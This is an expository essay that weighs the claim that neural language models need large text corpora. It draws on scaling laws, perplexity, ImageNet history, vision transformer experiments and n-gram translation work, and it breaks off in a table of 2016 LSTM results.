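# Scaling data and model size together: why large corpora are thought necessary for neural language models

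## The claim and the measures used to test it

A language model assigns a probability to each word that might come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants all begin as language models, which their developers train on corpora (collections of text) containing trillions of words. The belief that such models need a great deal of text is older than these products. In *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016) at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research teams, wrote that learning a very good model of human language is a complex task that "will require large models, and thus large amounts of data". They also argued that a "leap in scale" had already brought great advances in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, and gave the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

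The passage contains three claims, and any one of them could be true without the others:

- A good model of language must be large.
- A large model needs a large amount of text.
- Growth in data is what made deep learning advance.

Jozefowicz and colleagues offered the first two as a belief. All their experiments used one corpus of about 0.8 billion words, so they could show what a larger network gains but gave no direct evidence about a larger corpus. Their "leap in scale" also covers computing power, so crediting data alone goes further than they did. "Require" is also a strong word. It is fairly easy to show that more text helps a model, but harder to show that text and model size must grow together. It is harder still to show that no good model could come from a small corpus, since a large corpus might only be the easiest way to get a result that better methods could reach with less text.

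### How a language model learns

In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a language model takes the words "so long and thanks for" as input and returns a probability for every possible next word, perhaps 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the" and very little for "wasn't". To generate text, a program draws a word according to these probabilities, adds it to the input and repeats.

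In practice the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens before the model processes it. English tokens are fairly close to words. The corpus used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) held 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens. Other languages often need more tokens per word, and a 12-word German example in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook splits into 27 tokens.

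A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside its network. Their count, written N, is the model's size. Training usually starts from random parameters. The training program feeds the model a stretch of the corpus, checks the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. It repeats this for billions or trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answers, and this is much of the reason corpora could grow so large. Developers call this stage pretraining. Commercial assistants go through further training afterwards, but the 2016 claim concerns pretraining.

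"Large amounts of data" can refer to training tokens or unique tokens. Training tokens (D) are all the tokens processed in training, including repeats. Unique tokens (U) are the tokens in the corpus, each counted once no matter how many times it is used in training. One of the 2016 models made 50 full passes, or epochs, over a corpus of about 0.8 billion words, so its U was about 0.8 billion and its D about 40 billion. Dividing D by the number of parameters (N) gives tokens per parameter, the usual measure of how much text a model was trained on relative to its size. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on over 15 trillion tokens, or about 37 tokens per parameter.

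Repeated passes over a small corpus risk overfitting, which means fitting the training text so closely that predictions on new text get worse. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a simple model that predicts each word of Shakespeare from the three before it. Shakespeare's works contain only 884,647 words, and "It cannot be" has just six continuations in them, so the model's output includes phrases copied directly from *King John*. Regularization is any change to training that limits overfitting. For instance, dropout switches off a random part of the network at each step, and weight decay keeps pulling the parameters towards zero.

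The most natural reading of "thus" in the 2016 sentence seems to be that a large network needs a large corpus because it can overfit a small one by memorizing it. If that is the reason, regularization bears directly on the claim, because better regularization might reduce the amount of text a large network needs.

### Loss, perplexity and bits per byte

Researchers evaluate a language model on held-out text, which they keep out of the training corpus. The standard measure is the loss, or cross-entropy, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token in that text. Less likely tokens therefore add more to the loss.

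Suppose the held-out text is three words long and the model gave the true words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, the surprises are 1, 2 and 3 bits. Their average, 2 bits per word, is the loss. Perplexity is 2 raised to that power, which here is 4. On average, the model did as well as if it had picked each word from four equally likely candidates. With natural logarithms, the same loss is about 1.39 nats, and the perplexity is *e* raised to that power, which is still 4.

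The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1, while a model that gives every token equal probability has a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size. Real models fall in between. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal*. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used only the frequency of each word, 170 for the one that also used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two.

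Progress looks larger when measured in perplexity than in loss. The 2016 work lowered the best single-model perplexity on its benchmark from 51.3 to 30.0, a fall of 42 percent. The loss fell from 5.68 to 4.91 bits per word, or 14 percent.

Both measures depend on the tokenizer. The three words in the example have a total surprise of 6 bits. A second model might split the same text into six tokens and also reach a total of 6 bits. Its loss would be 1 bit per token and its perplexity 2, though it predicts the text no better. Bits per byte corrects for this by dividing the total surprise by the length of the raw text in bytes. If the three words take up 12 bytes (a byte is roughly one English letter or space), both models score 0.5. This correction works because, as *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) observes, the amount of information in a text stays the same however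 one divides it.

Even bits per byte depends partly on the tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that give every token the same probability. Their scores differed even though none of the models had learned anything, because a larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel out. On English web text, a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best, and two published tokenizers with the same vocabulary size differed by 0.88 bits per byte. Training experiments that use one tokenizer throughout avoid this problem, but small gaps between models from different developers are less reliable.

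No model can bring the loss to zero, because the earlier text often doesn't determine the next word. Many names could follow "My sister's name is", for example. The loss that remains even for the best possible model is called the irreducible loss. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of many models and calculating where the curve would level off.

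### Training compute and power laws

Training compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. For a standard network with N parameters trained on D tokens, it is roughly 6ND. Kaplan and colleagues derived this rule by counting the operations per token. Processing a token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, for a total of 6N. The rule ignores some operations whose number grows with the length of the input, and their N also excludes the parameters that encode the vocabulary and word positions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

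Under this rule, model size and the amount of text trade off within a fixed compute budget C, so doubling the model halves the number of tokens it can process. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss for that budget. Repeated text takes as much compute to process as new text, since D includes both, although the model may well learn less from it.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from model size, training tokens or compute. Most take the form of a power law, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, gives in this shape:

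L = L∞ + A · X^(−α)

Here X is the model size, the amount of text or the compute, L∞ is the irreducible loss, A is a constant, and the exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss, the reducible part, shrinks as X grows. Kaplan and colleagues fitted an α of 0.095 for the amount of text, using a formula without the L∞ term. If α is 0.1, ten times as much text removes about 21 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes 2^10, or about a thousand, times as much text.

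On ordinary axes, such a curve drops steeply and then becomes nearly flat. On logarithmic axes, where every tenfold increase covers the same distance, the loss that remains after subtracting the irreducible loss falls on a straight line with slope −α. *From Approximation to Emergence* cautions that the law is a local empirical fit and that the slope can differ from one setting to another. The line may therefore not continue beyond the fitted data.

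### Three senses of learning language well

Very different abilities can lower a model's loss. Jurafsky and Martin's example sentences include "The square root of 4 is" and "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". Completing the first takes arithmetic and the second takes a fact about literature, while many other sentences require only grammar. "A very good model of human language" could therefore mean a model with low loss, one that reliably prefers grammatical sentences, or one that encodes a great deal of knowledge about the world. The amount of text the model needs depends heavily on which of these one means.

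Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) give the clearest demonstration in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*. They compared versions of RoBERTa, a network that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides, trained on between 1 million and about 30 billion words. To test grammar they used BLiMP, a set of pairs of nearly identical sentences in which only one is acceptable, and counted how often a model gave the acceptable sentence the higher probability. With 100 million words of training text, accuracy was within 9 points of the human level, and increasing the text to 30 billion words added only 6 points. They also tested the models on five tasks from SuperGLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. Most scores on these tasks rose fastest beyond 1 billion words, and almost none had levelled off at 30 billion.

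So 100 million words may be nearly enough for grammar, while 30 billion are too few for the commonsense knowledge and other skills that such tasks seem to demand. But the 30-billion-word model was also trained on news and web pages, which the smaller models lacked, so the last step changes both the amount and the kind of text. Lowering loss has no natural stopping point, since under a power law more text brings some gain at any scale.

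Even within a single set of models, those that do better in one of the three senses may not do better in another. Schaeffer and Koyejo examined 85 versions of one network, trained on the same documents with different tokenizers, and found practically no correlation (0.02) between bits per byte and BLiMP scores. This is weak evidence about models whose amounts of training text differ a thousandfold, because the 85 versions were much alike in size and training, and their task scores varied little more than chance differences between training runs would produce.

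Loss remains the usual yardstick for pretraining, and Pachocki (2026), chief scientist at OpenAI, proposed it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as a shared measure of progress across AI companies. Kaplan (2026), Pachocki's counterpart at Anthropic, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but noting that it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. The omission is large, since Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen about half as fast as capability at the frontier of such models. Whether a corpus is large enough for a given skill can therefore depend on how the model is trained after pretraining.

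### What each kind of evidence can establish

Historical cases such as ImageNet can show that a field advanced after its data grew, but computing power and methods tend to improve over the same years, so the cause is hard to isolate. Theorists can use assumptions about the statistics of language to derive how loss should fall with more text, but the result is only as good as those assumptions. The best evidence on whether size and text must grow together comes from controlled experiments that vary N, D or U and hold the rest fixed. These experiments cover only the methods and scales that someone has tried, so they cannot prove that a large corpus is necessary, though one good model trained on a small corpus would refute that claim. People come close to being a counterexample, since Zhang and colleagues estimate that a human learner receives around 10 to 100 million words of language input,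 but a child also learns from sight, touch and other people. Deployed models provide evidence at scales that few outside researchers can afford, but with less control. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that loss across OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the years before, but they plot loss against release date, which cannot separate the effect of more text from that of larger networks or better training.

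## ImageNet and the growth of image datasets

Jozefowicz and colleagues took ImageNet as their example of a leap in scale. It gave researchers far more labelled photographs than they had before, but most of the fall in error rates that followed came while the number of training images stayed the same. ImageNet is still the usual evidence that growth in data moved deep learning forward, though its history only partly supports that view.

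### Building ImageNet

Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) at Princeton described the project in *ImageNet*. They took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into concepts and arranges the concepts in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog. WordNet has about 80,000 noun concepts. They aimed to illustrate most of these with 500 to 1,000 photographs each, around 50 million in total.

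The ImageNet team queried several image search engines with each concept's synonyms and their translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. This produced over 10,000 candidate images per concept, but only about one search result in ten showed the concept, so workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, read a definition of the concept and marked the images that contained it.

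Workers make mistakes and disagree, so several judged each image. The number of votes needed depended on the category. Two votes in favour and none against gave 97 percent confidence that an image showed a cat, but only 83 percent that it showed a Burmese cat. In a check of 80 concepts, 99.7 percent of the images were correctly labelled.

By 2009 ImageNet held 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories. Among the datasets researchers had commonly used until then, LabelMe had 37,000 images, PASCAL VOC had 30,000 and Caltech-101 had 9,000, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024).

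TinyImage, another image collection of the time, was larger than ImageNet, with 80 million pictures, but they measured only 32 by 32 pixels, and at most a quarter of them were likely to match their label. Deng and colleagues tested whether cleaning the data helped, using a simple method that labels a new photograph by a vote among the 100 most similar ones. It recognized animals better with the cleaned images than with the raw search results, even though cleaning had removed most of the pictures. This was some evidence, as early as 2009, that the quality of the data mattered as well as the amount.

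From 2010 the project ran an annual competition on a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, and "training on ImageNet" usually means training on this subset. According to the machine learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the categories include 118 dog breeds but only three kinds of person.

### The 2012 network

In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto won the competition with a neural network now called AlexNet, which they described in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in the image. This builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears and keeps the number of parameters down. AlexNet still had 60 million parameters, in eight layers. Training it took about 90 passes over the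 1.2 million images and lasted five to six days on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips designed for video games.

The competition measured top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label is not among a model's five best guesses. The winning entry had an error of 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up.

The 15.3 percent error rate comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which were first trained on all of ImageNet, which by then had 15 million images. A single network trained only on the competition images had an error of 18.2 percent, and an average of five such networks had an error of 16.4 percent. A single network with one extra layer, trained first on all 15 million images, had an error of 16.6 percent. The comparison between the two single networks is the closest thing in the 2012 work to a test of more data. Roughly twelve times as many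 images, together with the extra layer, reduced the error by 1.6 points, while the single network without them was already 8 points ahead of the runner-up.

Overfitting was a serious problem even with 1.2 million images, and Krizhevsky and colleagues took several measures against it:

- They trained on random crops of each photograph and on mirror images of those crops. This multiplied the number of distinct training examples by 2,048, though the copies are of course very similar to one another.
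- They randomly shifted the colours and brightness of the images, which lowered the error of the network's single best guess (top-1 error) by over one point.
- They used dropout at a rate of one half in two of the three final layers. Training then took about twice as many steps.

Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained their 2012 ImageNet network on random crops of the images. They wrote that without the crops, they would have had to use much smaller networks to avoid overfitting. They also applied a little weight decay, which they found helped the network fit the training images as well as guarding against overfitting.

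### Data, hardware and design

The 2012 runner-up had the same 1.2 million competition images as the winner, so the amount of data explains little of the gap between them. It does not explain the later progress either, because the competition's training set did not grow while networks became deeper, hardware became faster and training methods improved. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists a winning error of 28.2 percent in 2010, 3.57 percent in 2015 and 2.25 percent in 2017, compared with about 5 percent for a trained person.

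The images may still have been necessary for large networks to win. To find out, someone would have had to retrain AlexNet with fewer images and everything else unchanged, then vary each of the other ingredients in the same way. Krizhevsky and colleagues ran only some of these tests. Halving the number of filters in each convolutional layer, so that the network fitted on one GPU, raised top-5 error by 1.2 points. Removing any of the middle layers raised top-1 error by about 2 points. They reported "substantial overfitting" without dropout or the random crops but gave no error figures, and they did not report training on a fraction of the images. These results therefore can't show how much of the 8-point lead came from data, hardware, network design or regularization.

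Hardware also limited training. Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* estimates that training took about 6.5 × 10^17 operations, which would have taken an ordinary processor of the time well over a month. Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote that there were enough images to train networks too big to fit in one GPU's memory. They expected both "faster GPUs and bigger datasets" to improve results.

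The people involved have since credited both data and computing power. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the three researchers wrote that deep networks had disappointed in the 1980s because they needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation". In the epilogue they called the labelled dataset "the essential missing ingredient". Hsu (2025), a historian at the Computer History Museum, concluded in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, which Hinton reviewed, that neural networks, large datasets and GPUs each depended on the other two. Hsu writes that Sutskever already believed the performance of neural networks would grow with the amount of data, and saw ImageNet as the opportunity to show it. The book *Learning to Play* (2026) also attributes the breakthrough to algorithms, computing power and labelled data together.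 These judgements are informed, but nobody measured how much each factor contributed.

ImageNet also gave every research group the same test, a benefit that had little to do with the size of its training set. The shared test made better methods easy to recognize. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) points out that researchers adopted dropout and batch normalization, a technique that stabilizes training, because both improved results on ImageNet.

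### Why smaller datasets would not have been enough

Krizhevsky and colleagues made a rough argument about overfitting by counting bits of information. Naming one of 1,000 categories takes about 10 bits, so each labelled image constrains the network by at most 10 bits. The 1.2 million images therefore provide at most about 12 million bits, or one for every five parameters, which they found was too little to prevent considerable overfitting.

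The same calculation gives a far worse result for Caltech-101. Its 9,000 images fall into about 100 categories, which gives less than 7 bits per image and about 60,000 bits in total, or one bit for every thousand parameters of AlexNet. A great many parameter settings would label all the training images correctly, but most of them would fail on new photographs, and the data provide almost no basis for choosing the ones that would work. The calculation is only a heuristic, because the design of a convolutional network rules out many bad solutions in advance.

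Experiments support the same conclusion. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus trained a network similar to AlexNet on Caltech-101 alone and reached 46.5 percent accuracy. When they kept the layers learned from ImageNet and retrained only the last layer on Caltech-101, accuracy rose to 86.5 percent. Some Caltech images also appear in ImageNet, but this seems unlikely to explain a 40-point gap.

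The amount of data a neural network needs depends on the task as well as on its number of parameters. Hsu notes that DanNet, a convolutional network from a Swiss laboratory that also trained on GPUs, won four image recognition contests in 2011 on smaller datasets. Handwritten digits vary much less than photographs of a thousand kinds of object, so a network needs fewer examples to learn them.

### Experiments with more images

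Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues (2017), most of them at Google, noticed that the largest training set in common use had stayed the same size for five years while networks grew larger and GPUs more powerful. In *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* they used JFT-300M, an internal Google collection of 300 million images. Software assigned the labels from web signals and user feedback, and about 20 percent of them were wrong.

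They trained a 101-layer network on these images and then continued its training on smaller datasets for particular tasks, a step called fine-tuning. Training first on JFT-300M raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5 to 79.2 percent. They also tested object detection, in which a model must find and name each object in a photograph, on the COCO dataset. The network scored 36.7 out of 100 after training on JFT-300M and 34.3 after training on ImageNet. These gains are modest for about 250 times as many images, though the wrong labels may have reduced them.

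Sun and colleagues then repeated the first stage on random subsets of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Detection scores rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points. This pattern can hold only over a limited range, since scores cannot exceed 100.

However, this experiment increased training length along with the number of unique images. Every run made four passes over its own subset, so the smallest processed 40 million images in total and the largest 1.2 billion. Longer training has its own effect. On the full collection, the detection score was 35.0 after 1.3 passes and 36.8 after four. The gains may also be underestimates, because the training settings came from experience with about a million images and nobody had tuned them for 300 million.

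The result most relevant to the 2016 claim is that the larger network gained more from the larger dataset. Moving from ImageNet to JFT-300M raised the detection score of a 50-layer network by 1.87 points and that of a 152-layer network by 3 points. An earlier study by other researchers had found that detection results levelled off at 100 million images, but Sun and colleagues suspected that its networks were too small to benefit. *On The State of Data In Computer Vision* (2021), a survey of this and similar work, reports that gains were also logarithmic on a collection of Instagram photographs, and that network size again appeared to limit them.

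Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) gave a clearer demonstration in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. They took the transformer, the network design that had become standard for language, and applied it to photographs by cutting each one into small patches and treating the patches like the tokens of a text. Unlike a convolutional network, this vision transformer has almost no built-in knowledge of images and has to learn from examples even which patches are neighbours. They trained it in several sizes on three datasets and measured its accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning:

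| Training images before fine-tuning | 86 million parameters | 307 million parameters | 632 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 million (ImageNet) | 77.91% | 76.53% | not reported |
| 14 million (ImageNet-21k, a larger part of the collection) | 83.97% | 85.15% | 85.13% |
| 303 million (JFT-300M) | 84.15% | 87.12% | 88.04% |

On the smallest dataset, the larger network did worse than the smaller one, even though Dosovitskiy and colleagues had tuned the regularization. On the largest dataset, it did clearly better. When the dataset grew from 14 million to 303 million images, the smallest network gained almost nothing, while the largest gained nearly 3 points. One would expect this pattern if data and model size have to grow together. Part of the advantage in the bottom row comes from longer training, since the two larger networks made 14 passes over JFT-300M and the smallest made 7.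 With 7 passes, the 307-million-parameter network reached 86.30 percent, still about 2 points ahead of the smallest.

Vision transformers did worse than convolutional networks when both were trained on ImageNet alone, but better when both were trained on JFT-300M. In a further test on random subsets of JFT-300M, a transformer did much worse than a convolutional network that used similar compute at 9 million images, but better from 90 million upwards. The assumptions built into the convolutional network apparently substituted for some of the extra images the transformer needed. The amount of data a network needs therefore depends on its design as well as its size. Better regularization might reduce that amount further, since Dosovitskiy and colleagues adjusted only three settings for the small datasets and none for the JFT-300M subsets.

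A larger dataset may also help for reasons other than reducing overfitting. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Google researchers replaced JFT-300M with a version of nearly 3 billion images and got a better model even before training had processed 300 million images. Neither run had repeated an image by then, so both had used the same number of different images. The most likely explanation seems to be that the new dataset had better or more varied images and labels, since it used about 30,000 categories and the old one about 18,000. Comparisons between datasets of different sizes can easily confuse the effect of size with the effect of content.

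### Matching ImageNet without using it

By 2018 most researchers who built object detectors started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and many assumed that they had to. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested this assumption in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*. They trained the same detectors on COCO twice, once starting from parameters trained on ImageNet and once from random parameters, and then repeated the comparison with fewer COCO images. Each score below is for the best training length. The PASCAL VOC experiments used a different detector, so their scores are not comparable with those for COCO.

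| Detection dataset | Training images | From random parameters | After ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 118,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
| COCO | 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| COCO | 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| COCO | 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| COCO | 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |
| PASCAL VOC | 15,000 | 77.6 | 82.7 |

Pre-training on ImageNet shortened training but made no real difference to a detector's final score when at least 10,000 COCO images were available. On the full COCO set, a detector starting from random parameters was 3.5 points behind after 180,000 training steps and needed about three times as many steps to catch up. Many earlier comparisons had stopped training too soon to show this. Even a network that needed about four times as much computation as the larger standard one showed no noticeable overfitting when trained on COCO alone, and it scored 50.9, against 50.3 with ImageNet pre-training.

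With 3,500 COCO images or fewer, the detectors trained without ImageNet fell far behind. They also failed on PASCAL VOC, even though it has 15,000 images and 10,000 were enough on COCO. He and colleagues suspected that the reason is the number of labelled objects, which averages about 7 per image in COCO and 2.3 in PASCAL VOC. A rough calculation supports them. The 10,000 COCO images contain about 70,000 labelled objects, while the two sets on which the detectors failed contain fewer, about 35,000 in PASCAL VOC and 25,000 in the 3,500 COCO images. By the same count, the full COCO set is larger than its number of images suggests, with over 800,000 labelled objects compared with ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled images.

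These results count against the idea that a detector must first be trained on a large general collection, but they don't show that data is unimportant. He and colleagues answered "Yes" when asking whether the field needs big data, but they advised collecting more of it for the task at hand, since the gains from general collections were shrinking. They cite a study in which using about 3,000 times as many images as ImageNet added only around 1.5 points on COCO. Sun and colleagues had found a larger gain from far fewer images, so the size of the benefit probably depends on the detector and on how long it trains.

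### From photographs to text

The analogy with language is weakest on labels. Large image networks had too little to learn from until someone organized the work of checking millions of photographs by hand for ImageNet. A shortage of labelled examples never held language models back, because text needs no hand labelling. Jozefowicz and colleagues used a corpus of about 0.8 billion words, and a network makes one prediction per word in a single pass, over 600 times as many as ImageNet's 1.2 million labels.

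The interaction between data and network size carries over better to language models, particularly since Dosovitskiy and colleagues used nearly the same kind of network, but their main results depend on labels. They also tried something closer to word prediction, hiding half the patches of each photograph and training an 86-million-parameter network to predict the average colours of the missing ones. This network reached 79.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet, 2 points better than training from scratch but 4 points worse than training on labelled images first. The method also gained about as much from ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs as from 300 million. This was a preliminary trial with one fairly small network, but it gives some reason to doubt that a larger collection helps every prediction task equally, so the case for large text corpora has to rest mainly on experiments with text.

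## Word prediction before 2018: larger corpora and larger networks

Years before 2016, researchers had trained word-prediction models on as many as two trillion tokens, but those models were tables of counts, not neural networks. Most of the early evidence about the effect of more data comes from simpler methods like these, in experiments that varied the amount of text. Jozefowicz and colleagues kept the text fixed and varied the network, so their results are evidence about the effect of network size.

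### N-gram models

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of such sequences. Suppose "red" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus and "red wine" 300 times. A 2-gram model then gives "wine" a probability of 3 percent after "red". A 5-gram model bases its prediction on the previous four words in the same way. The three models that Jurafsky and Martin trained on the *Wall Street Journal* were n-gram models with n equal to 1, 2 and 3.

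Longer sequences narrow down the next word better, but they are much rarer. The vocabulary in the 2016 experiments had 793,471 words, which allows about 630 billion different pairs and 5 × 10^17 triples. Most of these are nonsense, but any corpus lacks many of the sensible ones too, and plain counting gives those a probability of zero. A single such sequence in the held-out text would make the loss infinite. Developers therefore smooth the counts by moving some probability to unseen sequences. *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, a patent application by Brants, Popat and colleagues (2008), describes one way to do this, called backing off. If a five-word sequence is missing from the table, the program looks up its last four words instead and applies a penalty.

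More text helps an n-gram model directly, because it replaces these fallbacks with real counts. The model also grows automatically, since every new sequence adds an entry to the table. Longer sequences help only up to a point. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, tested sequences of up to 20 words and found that even the largest models stopped improving at 5 to 7. N-gram models still have uses. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes one with a trillion tokens of text and no limit on n, which can improve the predictions of neural models.

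### Simple methods with a billion words

Banko and Brill (2001), in *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, tested how much existing methods improve with more training text. The task was to choose between words that writers often confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so no one has to label the examples by hand, and the same is true of next-word prediction. Banko and Brill trained four standard learning methods on corpora of 1 million to 1 billion words. The largest corpus was a thousand times larger than any used before for this task. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of corpus size, and none of the methods had levelled off at a billion words.

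A companion paper, *Mitigating the Paucity-of-Data Problem*, reported that the worst method trained on about 20 million words beat the best one trained on 1 million. A very simple method, which looked only at the words immediately before and after the gap, was among the best at 1 million words but the worst at 1 billion. More text helped every method, but it helped this one least, presumably because it used so little information.

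Banko and Brill then examined the errors that one of the better methods still made after training on a billion words. In 57 percent of them, the sentence contained a useful clue that had never appeared in the training text, so a larger corpus might have helped. In 42 percent, the clues the method used were not enough to determine the answer, so fixing the error required a better model, not more text.

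They also tested whether more text would help without correct labels. They started with 1 million labelled words and had a committee of ten classifiers label the rest, keeping only the cases where all ten agreed. Accuracy on "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 97.2 percent with 100 million extra words, but fell to 95.9 percent with 500 million. With a billion correctly labelled words, accuracy was 98.8 percent.

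### Trillions of words for translation

The largest n-gram models were built for machine translation. Translation systems of the 2000s combined a translation model, which scored how well a candidate English sentence matched the foreign original, with a language model, which scored how plausible the sentence was as English. The translation model could learn only from texts that came with translations, while the language model could learn from any English text, including most of the web.

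In 2005, Franz Och of Google presented a chart in which each doubling of the language model's training text improved translation by about the same amount, according to *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023). Franz and Brants, also at Google, wrote in *All Our N-gram are Belong to You* (2006) that they had "found that there's no data like more data". *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* (Brants, Popat and colleagues, 2007) describes language models trained on a corpus that Saphra and colleagues put at 2 trillion tokens.

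To handle so much text, Brants and colleagues at Google accepted a cruder form of smoothing, which they called Stupid Backoff. Its scores are not true probabilities. In a later comparison on a corpus of 0.8 billion words, it had a perplexity of 87.9 after its scores were converted to probabilities, worse than the 67.6 for Kneser-Ney smoothing, a more careful method.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, 2009) argues that simple models with a lot of data invariably "trump more elaborate models based on less data". Its main reason is that much of language consists of expressions that are individually rare but collectively common. A few general rules will miss these expressions, but a large enough table can store them. The paper suggests that, for many tasks, about a billion examples come close to covering every distinction people care about. It therefore recommends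 models that keep all the data over models that summarize it in a fixed set of parameters.

There was some support for this in Google's own product. Saphra and colleagues write that researchers found many ways to improve translation on small corpora by using grammatical structure, and that Google tested the promising ones at full scale. Yet its statistical system remained a lookup table of phrases to the end. But comparing a simple model that has more text with an elaborate one that has less cannot show which is better when both have plenty. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, made that comparison for English to Spanish, using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches one by a person:

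| Words of translated text | Statistical system | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

A bigger language model, trained on additional Spanish text, raised the statistical system's last score to 30.4. The neural network still scored higher without using that text, so "invariably" was too strong. The top row supports the other part of the 2016 claim, since the network was almost useless with very little text, while the table of phrases still had some use.

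### A larger benchmark

Much research on neural language models used the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words. Jozefowicz and colleagues argued that overfitting was the main issue on this dataset but not the main limitation of language modelling in general. On so little text, methods that limit overfitting score best, and extra model capacity helps little. Jozefowicz and colleagues added that many ideas that work on small datasets fail on larger ones. Banko and Brill had similarly found that the ranking of methods changed as the amount of data grew.

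Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013) had already published an alternative in *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling*. They took English text from a translation competition and removed duplicate sentences, which cut it from 2.9 billion words to 0.8 billion. They also shuffled the sentences, so a model cannot improve its score by using earlier sentences. The test set has about 160,000 words.

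They also tested the effect of model size while holding the text fixed. A 5-gram model with Kneser-Ney smoothing stored 1.1 billion n-grams and had a perplexity of 67.6. When they cut the table to 15 million n-grams, perplexity rose to 243.2. With another smoothing method, it rose only from 79.9 to 127.5. So a good n-gram model had to be large, although how much perplexity rose when the model shrank depended heavily on the smoothing method.

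Chelba and colleagues' best single model combined a recurrent neural network with a large set of weights for particular word sequences. A recurrent network reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers, called its state, that carries information forward. As the state grew from 256 to 512 and then 1,024 numbers, perplexity fell from 58.3 to 54.5 and then 51.3. All three versions had about 20 billion parameters, so the recurrent network must have accounted for a tiny fraction of them.

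### The 2016 experiments

Jozefowicz and colleagues dropped the word-sequence weights and built much larger recurrent networks. They used LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), whose gates control what the state keeps and discards. Ordinary recurrent networks of similar size had a perplexity about 5 points worse.

The main obstacle was the size of the vocabulary, because a network has to compute a score for all 793,471 words at each step to give each one a probability. During training, the network instead computed scores only for the correct words and a random sample of 8,192 others, which cut this part of the computation about a hundredfold. The best models still took three weeks to train on 32 GPUs.

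The table gives their main results, with the earlier record from Chelba and colleagues in the first row. Converting to bits makes the steps easier to compare.

| Network | Recurrent units per layer | Parameters (billions) | Perplexity | Bits per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier record | 1,024 | 20 | 51.3 | 5.68 |
| One layer | 512 | 0.82 | 54.1 | 5.76 |
| One layer | 1,024 | 0.82 | 48.2 | 5.59 |
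| One layer | 2,048 | 0.83 | 43.7 | 5.45 |
| One layer, no dropout | 8,192 | 3.3 | 37.9 | 5.24 |
| One layer, 50% dropout | 8,192 | 3.3 | 32.2 | 5.01 |
| Two layers | 8,192 | 1.8 | 30.6 | 4.94 |
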